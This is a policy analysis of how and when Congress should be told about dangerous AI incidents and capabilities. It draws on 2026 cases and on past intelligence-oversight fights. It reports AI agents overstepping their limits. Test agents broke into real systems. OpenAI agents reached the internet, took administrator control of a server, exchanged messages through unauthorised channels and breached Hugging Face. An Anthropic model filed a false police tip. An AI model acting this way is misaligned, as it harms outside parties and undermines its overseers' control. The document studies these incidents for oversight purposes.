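The Philadelphia police run a website that collects tips about unsolved murders. An Anthropic model filled in the site's form and wrote "I may have information regarding this case", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The tip arrived on 18 July, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which cites a local television station. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). More than 60 of the 81 days between the tip and the warning passed before Anthropic noticed the tip, and no reporting deadline would have shortened that period.

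Anthropic also took until late September to discover its model's visa applications, one from May and 19 from August, according to Curi and colleagues. When it told the State Department on 8 October, the first was more than four months old and the others were between five and ten weeks old.

The break-ins during Anthropic's hacking tests went unnoticed for longer than the August applications did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the earliest of the three Anthropic announced in July had happened in April. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Irregular, a testing contractor, had given the models internet access because of what Anthropic called a "misunderstanding". Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, about three months after the April break-in, and found all three within a day. The search eventually covered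 141,006 test runs but missed a fourth break-in, from January, which Anthropic found more than six months after it happened.

| Incident | From event to detection | From detection to telling those affected | From detection to public announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, 11–13 July | 8 days from its start | 1 day | 2 days |
| Earliest of the three Anthropic test break-ins, April | About 3 months | 3 days | 6 days |
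| False tip to Philadelphia police, 18 July | More than 2 months | At least 7 days | At least 9 days |
| Visa application, May | 4 to 5 months | At least 8 days | At least 9 days |
| Visa applications, August | 3 to 9 weeks | At least 8 days | At least 9 days |

In every row, detection took longer than disclosure, or about as long for the latest August applications. To speed up detection, Congress would need something other than a reporting deadline, such as a rule requiring developers to monitor AI agents as they run and to search old test records at regular intervals. OpenAI has since expanded a system that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. It estimates that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate with hindsight, but even a much less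 effective system could have saved more time than a stricter reporting deadline.

### Warning signs that OpenAI misread

The eight days in the table begin with the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before then, according to the company's technical report.

Around 26 May, one team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected an agent probing the internal network. Responders traced this to a hacking test and found that agents were using a software server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

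The server failed on 4 July under the volume of agent activity. The next day, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it, and they took it offline. OpenAI told the server software's maker about the flaw on 6 July and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July and broke into Hugging Face three days later.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not yet recognise its own connection to it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. A new alert on 19 July led investigators to find stolen Hugging Face credentials on 20 July, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI took about 55 days from the first sign to understand what its models were doing, and it told the public one day later.

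The wording of a reporting law affects which of these dates would start the reporting period. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the seven-day period depends on what the developer knows or reasonably believes, so OpenAI could have argued that it did not begin until 20 July. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72-hour period depends on whether the developer has learned enough facts to support a reasonable belief, so the discoveries of 5 July might have started it.

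Congress should also specify whose knowledge counts, both at a company and at its contractors. In September, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar published a letter asking again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July, because Anthropic had not answered the first time. A law could count the knowledge of any employee or contractor responsible for testing, monitoring or security. This would give companies a reason to make sure these people report what they see.

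### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic knew that Claude Mythos Preview was dangerous without having to discover a break-in. Its staff began using the model on 24 February 2026, and the company announced it on 7 April. Axios reported that staff of the House Homeland Security Committee received a briefing on 23 April. Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* reports that the company then briefed the chief information officers of federal agencies on 7 and 8 May and members of the House committee in mid-May. The members' briefing came about 80 days after internal use began and more than five weeks after the public announcement.

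A deadline could have shortened this wait, because most of it came after Anthropic understood what the model could do. It would also have made the timing depend less on the company's poor relations with the administration. Weeks before the announcement, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and President Trump had ordered the government to stop using its products. Anthropic also chose the order in which officials were briefed. House staff were briefed two weeks before the agencies' information officers were, so Congress did not always come last.

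### When Congress would have heard

Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, Congress would hear of an imminent or ongoing risk within nine days of the developer learning of it. The developer would have seven days to report the risk, and the Secretary of Commerce would have two days to pass the report on. For other matters, the limit would be 37 days, assuming Congress corrects the apparent drafting error in the Secretary's 30-day limit.

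The table applies these limits to the events of 2026. It assumes that the bills were already in force and covered each event, that everyone took the full time allowed, and that the FRONTIER Act's annual report came out every 1 January. For Mythos Preview, it also assumes that Anthropic recognised the danger by the day internal use began.

| Event and date of the developer's knowledge | AI Incident Reporting Act, urgent | AI Incident Reporting Act, other | FRONTIER Act annual report | Public announcement |
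|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 24 February | 5 March | 2 April | None, because it covers only incidents | 7 April |
| Hugging Face, counting from 26 May | 4 June | 2 July | 1 January 2027 | 21 July |
| Hugging Face, counting from 27 June | 6 July | 3 August | 1 January 2027 | 21 July |
| Hugging Face, counting from 5 July | 14 July | 11 August | 1 January 2027 | 21 July |
| Hugging Face, counting from 20 July | 29 July | 26 August | 1 January 2027 | 21 July |
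| Anthropic test break-ins, 24 July | 2 August | 30 August | 1 January 2027 | 30 July |
| False tip and visa applications, 30 September at the latest | 9 October | 6 November | 1 January 2027 | 9 October |

If OpenAI first knew of its incident on 20 July, its announcement came eight days before even the urgent deadline. Anthropic's July announcement also came before that deadline. The bill would not have informed Congress any sooner of incidents that companies publish this quickly. But it would have told Congress about Mythos Preview 33 days before the announcement if the Secretary had considered the risk urgent, and five days before if not.

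An urgent notice based on what OpenAI's staff saw on 27 June would have reached Congress by 6 July, five days before the Hugging Face break-in. But staff who saw no need to stop the test would have been very unlikely to report an imminent risk. The slower limit would probably have applied, and Congress could have heard as late as 3 August, after reading about the break-in in the news. A developer that misunderstands a warning sign may therefore both start counting toward the deadline late and put the report in the slower category.

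Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would receive a report within three days, but Congress would have received the annual summary 165 days after OpenAI connected its models to Hugging Face.

The bill's notice of emergency orders would be faster, but only if the Secretary issued an order. If a licensed assessor finds that a very large developer's model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary, who has no deadline for deciding whether to issue an order. OpenAI halted the hacking tests soon after the alert of 19 July, so a Secretary might reasonably have decided that no order was necessary.

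### Iran-Contra and the meaning of "timely"

Congress could require "timely" notice instead of setting a number of days. The White House did something similar in October when it told companies to disclose incidents "immediately". Iran-Contra is the main historical example of what can happen when Congress leaves a deadline vague.

On 17 January 1986 President Reagan signed a finding that authorised arms sales to Iran, partly in the hope of freeing American hostages in Lebanon. In it, he ordered the CIA's director not to tell Congress "until I otherwise direct".

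A Lebanese magazine revealed the arms sales on 3 November. The CIA's director briefed the committees on 21 November, 308 days after Reagan signed the finding. During that time, officials diverted some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua, although Congress had restricted aid to them. The attorney general disclosed the diversion on 25 November. If the committees had known about the sales from the start, they could have asked what happened to the money.

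The Justice Department later argued that "timely" notice could wait while disclosure still threatened the operation. This argument had some basis, since the hostages' lives might have depended on secrecy and the statute did not specify a number of days. But it let the president decide when the committees could begin to scrutinise his own decision. The Congressional Research Service reads the statute more narrowly, saying that Congress apparently expected heightened secrecy to last only a short time.

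The word "timely" covered both President Carter's brief silence about the 1980 hostage rescue, which most members reportedly understood, and a ten-month delay that led Congress to rewrite the law.

The 1991 rewrite did not settle how long a president could wait before giving notice. Congressional negotiators and President George H. W. Bush agreed that notice should normally come within a few days, but disagreed about whether he could take longer in exceptional cases, when a president would be most tempted to delay.

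A developer could also interpret the word loosely, arguing that notice was not yet due because its investigation was unfinished. Anthropic's investigation of its test break-ins continued from July into September. Congress has less reason to accept vague wording for AI companies, because they cannot claim the president's constitutional powers.

### Early and incomplete, or late and accurate

The best argument against a short deadline is that first accounts are often wrong. Early reports on Hugging Face suggested one or two agents had taken part, but about 700 had. In September, Anthropic withdrew its July explanation of what its models had believed. A notice from OpenAI in late June might have reassured Congress, because the staff on call thought the test could safely continue. Legislators who receive a mistaken account may design a law around it, or pay less attention to the next warning.

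Waiting also has drawbacks, because members of Congress will act on whatever account they have. OpenAI published its technical report 36 days after announcing the incident, but Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after the announcement. When Casar and his colleagues first wrote to Anthropic in August, they cited a newspaper article and the company's own blog post, according to the copy of the letter from Rep. Casar's office. An early notice would at least give members an account that the company had a legal duty to provide, including an admission of what it did not yet know.

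Congress does not need to be told as quickly as an agency does. Commerce may have to act within hours to stop an attack, but Congress will almost never pass a law within nine days. For most incidents, hearing a few days sooner matters mainly because members can ask what the agency is doing while the danger continues. The difference between hearing within a month and within a year matters much more, because in a year Congress could pass a law without knowing about the kind of incidents it was meant to prevent.

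For a dangerous capability, the most important date is the model's release. With five days' warning of Mythos Preview, the recipients could have arranged little more than a briefing. If they had had 33 days, they could also have asked whether hospitals and power companies were ready for a wave of newly discovered software flaws, and pressed the responsible agencies to prepare.

A sensible compromise is to require two reports, an early one and a fuller one later. The AI Incident Reporting Act does this in part, by allowing an incomplete first report and requiring supplemental ones later. The FRONTIER Act requires a way for developers to amend their reports, but does not explicitly require them to file a fuller one.

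Neither bill sets a date for that fuller account, so a company could give Congress a vague first notice and leave it uncorrected for months. Congress could instead require:

- a short notice within 72 hours, covering what happened, whether it is continuing, what the company has done and what it does not yet know
- a fuller report 30 days later, covering the cause and correcting any errors in the notice, even if the investigation is unfinished
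- further updates whenever the company learns something that substantially changes the account.

If the deadlines had run from 20 July, OpenAI's short notice would have been due on 23 July and its fuller report on 22 August. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, four days after the second deadline, so this timetable would have been demanding but realistic. The company would have to send both reports to Commerce and Congress at the same time, because otherwise the Secretary's delay would make each one reach Congress later.

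The first notice should fit on a page. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders were removing 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabling 311 software repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages. A long form about causes and national security implications would have taken time away from containment, and the responders could not yet have answered most of its questions.

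## Whether telling a few legislators in secret produces oversight

A warning to Congress does little good, however quickly it arrives, unless the members who receive it can question it and act on it. The best test of this is two secret programmes that began after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The executive branch told a handful of congressional leaders about each programme, and for years their objections changed almost nothing. Other members of Congress have changed what agencies were doing, usually when they had staff, documents or control of the money.

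### The CIA's interrogation programme

The CIA captured Abu Zubaydah, its first important al-Qaeda prisoner, in March 2002 and that August began subjecting him to waterboarding, which simulates drowning. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Leaders were told of CIA's methods*, CIA records show that the agency first told members of Congress about the new methods in September, when it briefed Porter Goss and Nancy Pelosi, the chair and ranking member of the House Intelligence Committee. They later disagreed about what the briefers had said. Pelosi said in 2009 that they told her the CIA was not using waterboarding. Goss wrote that he was "slack-jawed" to read members' claims that they had not understood the agency would actually use these methods.

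Early objections were rare. UPI (2007), citing unnamed officials who had spoken to the Washington Post, reported that only one member objected and that at least two lawmakers wanted the CIA to be tougher. Those officials had an interest in spreading the blame, but their account fits the mood of the time.

Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked for more information. The CIA put off further briefings until he left the post in January 2003, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Senate report says CIA repeatedly misled policymakers about interrogation program* (2014). Jane Harman, who succeeded Pelosi as ranking member of the House committee, wrote to the CIA's general counsel after a briefing in February 2003, asking whether the president had approved the interrogation methods and urging the agency not to destroy a videotape of Abu Zubaydah. The CIA destroyed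 its interrogation tapes in 2005.

Senator John D. Rockefeller IV, a West Virginia Democrat, learned about parts of the programme in 2003, when he became vice chair of the Senate committee. In *Additional Views*, a set of senators' comments on the committee's later study, he described his briefings as a "box checking exercise" that let the administration claim it had informed Congress. The CIA rejected his follow-up questions and at times did not let him consult his counsel or other staff. In 2005 he asked for more than 100 documents that the agency's inspector general had cited, and the CIA refused.

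It is hard to establish exactly what the CIA told these leaders, partly because the agency kept poor records. It did not write up two of its 2003 briefings until at least July 2004, according to emptywheel's *CIA Has No Idea What It Briefed Congress on Torture*, a blogger's reading of released documents. Another emptywheel post, *Senator Bob Graham* (2009), reports a radio interview in which Graham said the CIA had listed briefings for him on two dates when none took place.

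The full intelligence committees first heard about the CIA's interrogation methods in September 2006, four years after the first leaders had. By then the press had reported on waterboarding and other members were insisting on briefings, according to the Sun Journal. Senator Dianne Feinstein said in a speech printed in the Congressional Record's *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation* (2014) that the Senate committee's briefing was short and took place on the day President George W. Bush announced the programme to the public. She said Michael Hayden, the CIA's director, presented the methods as minimally harmful and referred to one as a "tummy slap".

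The committee got an accurate picture only when its staff read the CIA's own records, even though the agency had already briefed all its members. In December 2007 the New York Times revealed that the agency had destroyed the tapes. Hayden defended this partly by saying that Congress had not asked to see them, although the Senate committee had not known they existed. He offered the CIA's written cables as a substitute. Rockefeller, by then the chair, and Kit Bond, the vice chair, each sent two staff members to read them. By early 2009 the four had found descriptions of brutal, round-the-clock interrogations that differed starkly from Hayden's testimony.

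The committee then voted 14 to 1 to investigate. A small group of staff reviewed more than six million pages over nearly four years, according to the foreword to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). They checked 20 cases that the CIA had cited as evidence that its methods produced vital intelligence it could not have obtained otherwise, and concluded that none of them supported the claim. They also found that the CIA had given Congress, the White House and the Justice Department extensive inaccurate information about how the programme worked and what it achieved.

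In its formal reply, the CIA (2013) denied intentionally misleading anyone. It stood by its statements about 11 of the 20 cases, admitted errors or imprecise language in the other nine, and maintained that the intelligence in all of them had been valuable. It said the White House had decided to brief only the chair and vice chair of each committee, though the CIA "undoubtedly was comfortable" with this. It also said these leaders had received regular briefings and the inspector general's critical 2004 review of the programme. Roll Call's *Feinstein Unveils CIA Torture Report* (2014) reported that John Brennan, the CIA's director, was still disputing the study's account of the briefings when the committee published the study in December 2014.

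The CIA had reasonable grounds for some of its criticism. The committee approved the study by only 9 votes to 6. Because a criminal investigation was under way, its staff interviewed no CIA officials and relied on documents and on interviews that others had conducted. But the CIA agreed "in full" that it had never comprehensively analysed whether its methods worked, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The SSCI Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program*. Senator Mark Udall, whose comments appear alongside those of Rockefeller, wrote that the CIA's general counsel, Stephen Preston, also told the Senate in 2013 that the agency's briefings had included "inaccurate information". Even if nobody at the CIA meant to mislead, four staff members learned more from the cables in little over a year than the leaders had from four years of briefings.

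### The NSA's warrantless surveillance

After the September 11 attacks, President Bush authorised the NSA to monitor some Americans' international calls and emails without a warrant. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, his administration later said that it had briefed the Gang of Eight more than twelve times and that the members could have raised concerns. Some members denied having had any real chance to disapprove, and CBS News' *Dems Say They Never OK'd Spy Plan* reported similar denials.

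Rockefeller attended a briefing on 17 July 2003 and handwrote a letter to Vice President Dick Cheney the same day. "As you know, I am neither a technician, nor an attorney," he wrote (Media Matters, 2006). Because he could not consult staff or counsel, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He kept a copy in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure offices. He released the letter in December 2005, after the programme had become public (UPI, 2005).

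Pat Roberts, the Kansas Republican who then chaired the committee, said he had heard no objection from Rockefeller in nearly three years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Defends Domestic Spying*. Roberts also disputed that anything had prevented Rockefeller from acting on his concerns, The Washington Times (2005) reported.

Roberts's argument had some merit, because no statute clearly barred Rockefeller from telling the rest of the committee. But Rockefeller belonged to the minority and could not call a hearing. He could also have lost his briefings if he broke the administration's conditions. Silvestre Reyes, a Democrat who chaired the House committee, described similar limits. He could not bring a lawyer or a subject expert to restricted briefings during the Bush administration, and he said the administration and the intelligence agencies "called the shots", according to the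 Congressional Research Service.

It was also unclear which notice rules covered the two programmes. The law reserves Gang of Eight notice for covert action. In 2009 Dennis Blair, the incoming director of national intelligence, told the Senate committee that neither programme had been covert action, but Hayden said the interrogation programme "began life as a covert action", according to Secrecy News. If Blair was right, the law did not authorise the administration to use Gang of Eight notice for either programme.

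### Operations that changed after members objected

Members' objections have sometimes changed secret plans. In 1983 the CIA reportedly dropped a plan to overthrow the government of Suriname after both intelligence committees objected. In 2004 Time magazine reported that the Bush administration had scaled back secret help for favoured candidates in Iraq's coming elections. Members of both parties had questioned the plan, and Pelosi, by then the House minority leader, had complained to the national security adviser. A few leaders can therefore have some influence even without a committee vote, at least when the plan is easy to understand and has not yet begun.

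The committees had more leverage over the CIA's support for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. According to Snider's *The Agency and the Hill*, a history the CIA published in 2008, the Senate committee refused in 1983 to approve more money without a clearer statement of the operation's aims. President Ronald Reagan discussed a new finding with key senators before signing it, and the administration agreed that CIA personnel would not take part in paramilitary activities themselves. Congress then capped the next year's funding at $24 million and barred the CIA from using its contingency fund to exceed it.

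Early in 1984 the administration told the CIA to intensify its operations, which soon included mining Nicaraguan harbours. The Wall Street Journal revealed the agency's role on 6 April. Barry Goldwater, the Arizona Republican who chaired the Senate committee, wrote to CIA director William Casey that he was "pissed off". On 10 April the Senate voted 84 to 12 to condemn the mining.

Casey replied that he had mentioned the mining in two committee hearings and had briefed one member separately. Most members of the committee considered mining a harbour virtually an act of war and thought he should have emphasised it far more. Casey formally apologised after the vice chair, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, announced on television that he was resigning the post in protest. A developer could notify Congress of a dangerous capability just as unhelpfully, by mentioning it deep inside a 240-page technical report.

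The episode also led Congress to bar the CIA, the Defense Department and other intelligence agencies from using funds to support the contras, in a spending bill Reagan signed in October 1984. White House staff got around the ban by raising money from foreign governments and private donors, and later from the arms sales to Iran. When the committees noticed that the contras were still receiving weapons and asked whether the government was responsible, officials repeatedly denied it.

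The committees could check some of what officials told them by sending staff abroad. In the summer of 1984, members of the Senate committee worried that weapons meant for Afghan rebels were disappearing on the way. A staff member travelled to Pakistan to trace the supply line, though CIA officers strenuously objected.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

No committee overseeing secret work has had more access or authority than the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. It had its own professional staff and could hire scientists as consultants. Unlike other joint committees, it could send bills to the floor of both chambers. The Atomic Energy Commission needed Congress to authorise its construction projects and, from 1963, its entire budget, and the joint committee wrote the authorising bills. Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, agreements to share civilian nuclear technology with other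 countries also could not take effect until they had been before the committee for 30 days, which gave members time to object.

In late 1960 several of its members toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist from Los Alamos. They found American nuclear bombs mounted on allied aircraft, in some places with little more than a lone American sentry to stop an unauthorised take-off. They urged President John F. Kennedy's administration to fit the weapons with electronic locks, and in June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for nuclear weapons in Europe. The members found the danger without any official notifying them, because they could visit the bases with a scientist who could explain what they were seeing.

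However, the committee also promoted nuclear technology. Its leaders pressed for more weapons and reactors, and by the 1970s critics were accusing it of neglecting safety. The joint committee on AI that Ashley Deeks proposes could similarly end up promoting AI and neglecting safety.

### What separated the cases

| Case | Who in Congress knew | Access for staff and experts | Control of money | What members achieved |
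|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA interrogation, 2002–06 | Mainly the leaders of the two intelligence committees | Little, and at times none | Weak, because most members did not know | No visible change |
| NSA surveillance, 2001–05 | The Gang of Eight, or some of them | None | Weak, for the same reason | No known change |
| CIA interrogation, 2007–14 | Both full committees | Senate staff read millions of pages | Ordinary budget powers | A detailed study, mostly after the programme had ended |
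| Contras, 1983–84 | Both full committees | Staff and members could question officials and visit the region | Strong | Narrower aims, a spending cap and then a ban |
| Atomic energy, 1946–77 | The 18 members of the joint committee | Its own staff and scientific consultants | Strong | Changes in weapons policy, but weak scrutiny of safety |

Harman, Rockefeller and Goldwater all objected and none of them had a veto, so the right to object does little to explain these differences. Goldwater had more effect because the CIA needed his committee's support to get more money. A larger group also helped, since a whole committee can vote, hold hearings and divide the work. The atomic energy committee did these things with only 18 members, so oversight does not require telling every member of Congress.

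Written records mattered mainly afterwards, when people disagreed about what had happened. Staff access made the clearest difference within a single case. The Senate committee learned much more about the interrogation programme once its staff could read the cables.

The known cases probably understate what small briefings achieve, because the public may never hear about a plan that a president quietly abandoned after a few leaders objected. According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters of Gang of Eight notice also argue that the leaders can take their concerns directly to the president. Pelosi's complaint about the Iraqi elections suggests that this sometimes works, though she did not need technical knowledge to make it.

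### How Congress could act on a notice about AI

Control of federal spending helped Congress in the contra case, but it would not work on an AI developer that spends its own money. Congress would have more influence over the Commerce Department. After 1954, private companies could build nuclear reactors with their own money, but they needed licences from the Atomic Energy Commission, which the joint committee oversaw. Members who received a notice about an AI model could similarly press Commerce to use its export controls or, if the FRONTIER Act passed, its emergency powers. If the Secretary refused, they could threaten the department's budget, and senators could delay its nominees. Congress could also stop agencies from buying the developer's products, which would matter most to a company with large government contracts.

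None of this would help much if the notice arrived on the day of a model's release. One solution is to require advance notice, as the law on arms exports does. The executive branch must generally notify Congress 15 or 30 days before the State Department licenses a private company's large arms sale abroad. Congress can pass a resolution to block the sale, but the president can veto the resolution. In practice, the leaders of the foreign affairs committees have often delayed sales or won changes by objecting during an informal review before the formal notice.

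Congress could likewise require a developer to wait 30 days after giving notice before releasing a model with a sufficiently dangerous capability. Members could use that time to question the company and press Commerce to decide whether to intervene. The delay might leave hospitals or software makers without a model they need for defence, but exempting limited releases to defenders, like that of Claude Mythos Preview, would reduce this problem. A waiting period would not address models that a company never meant to release.

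### Help in judging a capability claim

Suppose a notice reports that novices with a model's help scored 55% on a test of planning a biological weapon, while those without it scored 30%. Before reacting, a member would need to know who the novices were, whether the unaided group could use the internet, whether the model's safeguards were on, and whether a good plan on paper would work in a laboratory. A developer could emphasise whichever details made the result look least alarming, and few members have staff who would recognise this.

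Congress used to have more help of this kind. Its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on scientific questions, had about 140 staff when Congress stopped funding it in 1995. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, created a science and technology team in 2019. This team could examine how Commerce handled a notice. But the office generally has no right to inspect a private developer's records, so a notification law would have to grant it one.

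The Commerce Department's testing centre has relevant expertise, but it is part of the executive branch, and members may need to check whether that branch is playing down a danger. Congress could instead set up a small technical staff with security clearances to serve both parties. The staff would need to see original test records and question the researchers who produced them. Otherwise it would rely, as the Senate committee did in 2006, on a summary from the organisation being overseen.

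The unit could be small, judging by how much three outside investigators learned from the transcripts of the Hugging Face break-in. A few permanent staff could do similar work for Congress and bring in biologists or security experts when a notice required them.

### Whether notice makes legislators complicit

Telling legislators about a danger can also protect the people responsible for it. In early 2003 the CIA wanted committee leaders to remain "aware of and approve" its actions, according to an inspector general's report quoted in emptywheel's *More on CIA's Fictions about Congressional Briefings* (2009). In declassified slides published by the National Security Archive, the CIA defended its interrogation methods partly by saying it had fully disclosed them to the committees' leaders.

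Officials can also exaggerate what members agreed to. In 2007 Attorney General Alberto Gonzales testified that congressional leaders at a March 2004 meeting had reached a consensus that the surveillance should continue despite the Justice Department's objections. Rockefeller, Pelosi and others who attended denied it.

Some legislators would rather not be told secrets. In 1956 Leverett Saltonstall, a Republican senator who helped oversee the CIA, told the Senate that he would prefer not to know some things about its work. Not knowing would have protected him from blame, but it would also have left one fewer person able to question the CIA.

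The usual reply to the worry about complicity is that notice creates a record, so members have to answer for what they did with the information. The two letters of 2003 partly support this. Harman and Rockefeller could later prove that they had raised concerns in 2003, whereas Pelosi and Goss had no agreed record to settle their dispute. A full record would also have identified the lawmakers who reportedly asked for tougher methods. But Rockefeller's letter did not change the surveillance programme, and voters could not read it for more than two years. A record helps hold members accountable later but does not give them more power to act at the time.

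The same problem would arise if a developer told ten leaders about a dangerous model and someone later used it in an attack. The company would point out that Congress had known, and the leaders might reply that they had not understood the notice or had no power to intervene. Congress could prepare by stating in the law that receiving a notice is not approval of the model and does not reduce the developer's liability. Every notice should be in writing, and the committees' staff should keep a dated copy.

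The law could also let any recipient send written questions or objections and require the developer and Commerce to answer them within, say, 14 days. Rockefeller never received such an answer from the CIA. This rule would give a member who was worried about a model a practical way to pursue the matter, and it would make it harder for a member who ignored the notice to claim later that nothing could have been done.

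## What has to stay secret, and whether legislatures can keep it

A written notice that staff can study is more useful to Congress than an oral briefing for a few leaders, but it is easier to leak. The harm from a leak would depend on what the notice contains, and most of what legislators need to know about a dangerous model would be of little use to an attacker.

### Sorting the contents of a notice

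| Content | Harm if it leaked | How long it stays sensitive | What legislators need |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact that a model has a dangerous capability | Usually small, though it tells thieves which model to steal | Until the company announces it | All of it |
| How testers brought the capability out, such as the prompts they used | Other people could repeat the method | Until the developer blocks it, or indefinitely if anyone can download the model | A general description |
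| Unrepaired software flaws | Attackers could exploit them immediately | Until most users have installed a repair | How many there are, what they affect and when repairs are due |
| Details that would help someone make a weapon | Potentially catastrophic | Permanently | The type of weapon and how much the model helps |
| Trade secrets, such as training methods | Competitors gain at the company's expense | Often years | Rarely anything |
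| News that could move share prices | Some people trade on it unfairly | Until it is public | Often the whole of it, because the capability is itself the news |

A notice about a model that helps novices plan a biological weapon could give the novices' test scores with and without the model, the conditions of the test and the security of the weights. It would not have to name the pathogen or describe any step in making it. Anthropic did something similar in public. It announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in every major operating system, but it did not publish instructions for exploiting the ones that were still unrepaired.

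Even a one-sentence notice can occasionally reveal too much. If it said that a model had found a gap in the screening that DNA suppliers use to block dangerous orders, other people would know where to look. Staff who check what a developer reports also need more than a summary, because they may have to read what the model wrote.

Congress already has ways to separate a warning from its hazardous details. It publishes the text of its annual intelligence bills and puts the secret budget figures in a classified annex. An AI notice could likewise have an unclassified page for members and an annex for the few people who need the details. For the most hazardous material, the developer could keep the annex on its own premises and let congressional staff read it there. The FRONTIER Act would allow developers to impose such conditions on their outside auditors, including limits on taking notes. The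 developer could also give Congress a cryptographic hash of the annex, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the document.

Reading rooms let more members see a document without giving them copies. The Bush administration classified 28 pages on possible Saudi support for the hijackers in Congress's 2002 report on the September 11 attacks. Members could read the pages in a secure room at the Capitol but could not reveal their contents. Several who had read them campaigned for their release, and the public saw most of the text in 2016.

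Cleared staff are scarcer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), each House member may have two personal staff with security clearances, and neither may have access to the most restricted intelligence. Senators also get two, plus a third if they sit on certain committees, such as Armed Services or Foreign Relations. The Commerce and Energy committees, whose chairs would receive notices under the AI Incident Reporting Act, are not on that list. Committee staff can hold clearances too, but the chair decides which positions need them. A ranking member who received an AI notice might therefore depend on a chair from the other party to get an adviser cleared to read the annex.

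### Does Congress leak?

Presidents often cite the risk of leaks as their reason for not informing Congress. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, President Trump said he had not fully informed Congress because it "does have a tendency to leak", according to KSL's *Democratic lawmakers say they were misled on Venezuela, demand a plan*. The New York Times and the Washington Post still learned of the raid shortly before it began, but held the story to avoid endangering troops, according to Semafor's *News organizations held off on reporting Venezuela raid* (2026). Since the administration had kept its plans from Congress, the newspapers more likely learned of them from someone in the executive branch.

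The same argument took place forty years earlier. The columnists Evans and Novak (1986) accused lawmakers of "leaking too many vital secrets" in *Congress Is Crippling the CIA*. Senator Patrick Leahy, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had put most of the blame on the White House in a speech that April. Greene (1986) reported in *Leahy Slams Administration on Leaks; Urges Greater Compliance on Oversight* that Leahy complained his committee often learned of important intelligence matters from the press before getting a "breathless call" from the agency concerned.

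Leahy's own conduct also gave an example for the other side. In 1987 he acknowledged that he had let a television reporter read part of a draft report on the Iran-Contra affair. The report was unclassified, but the committee had voted not to release it. Leahy had left the committee by the time he acknowledged this.

There are several other documented cases:

- In January 1976 the journalist Daniel Schorr obtained a secret House report on the intelligence agencies. The House then voted to withhold the report, but the Village Voice published much of it the following month. An ethics investigation never identified Schorr's source.
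- In June 2002 CNN broadcast the wording of two messages that the NSA had intercepted on the eve of the September 11 attacks. The agency's director had described them to members in a closed session that day. Prosecutors charged nobody, and the Senate ethics committee closed its investigation of one senator, who denied being the source.
- In 2018 James Wolfe, the Senate Intelligence Committee's former director of security, pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters. Prosecutors did not charge him with disclosing classified information.

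These cases show that members and staff sometimes reveal secrets, but not how often. The best evidence on frequency comes from L. Britt Snider's *Sharing Secrets with Lawmakers* (1997), a study published by the CIA. Intelligence officials told him that Congress generally protected what they gave it. Apart from a few well-known and fairly old cases, none of the agency staff he interviewed could name a leak by a member or an aide. None of them thought leaks were a serious enough problem to justify giving Congress less information.

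These officials knew what they had shared and had little reason to hide leaks by Congress, although Congress funded their agencies. Snider had been the Senate committee's general counsel. His study is also nearly thirty years old and concerns intelligence reports, which members may treat more carefully than a company's reports of problems.

The available numbers do not allow a fair comparison with the executive branch. Agencies refer suspected leaks to the Justice Department for criminal investigation, and The Intercept (2021) reported that the CIA made the vast majority of the referrals in records obtained by a watchdog group. But a referral shows only that an agency's secret appeared in the press, and someone outside the agency may have revealed it. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) pointed out that the published totals do not distinguish leaks by agencies from leaks by congressional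 committees.

Investigators seldom find out who leaked intelligence. The FBI identified only 14 suspects in intelligence leaks over five years, and prosecutors had charged none of them at the time of its report, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FBI Found 14 Intel Leak Suspects in Past 5 Years* (2010). Millions of people in agencies, the armed forces and contractors hold clearances, so the executive branch could leak far more in total than Congress, even if the average member of Congress were less discreet than the average official.

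Executive officials also disclose secrets as part of their jobs. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Some Unauthorized Disclosures of Classified Info Are Routine*, Pentagon spokesman Kenneth Bacon told reporters in 2000, "I refer to classified information a lot." He said he did so carefully and after consulting intelligence officials. Members of Congress usually lack the authority to reveal such information, so the same statement can count as a leak if it comes from them.

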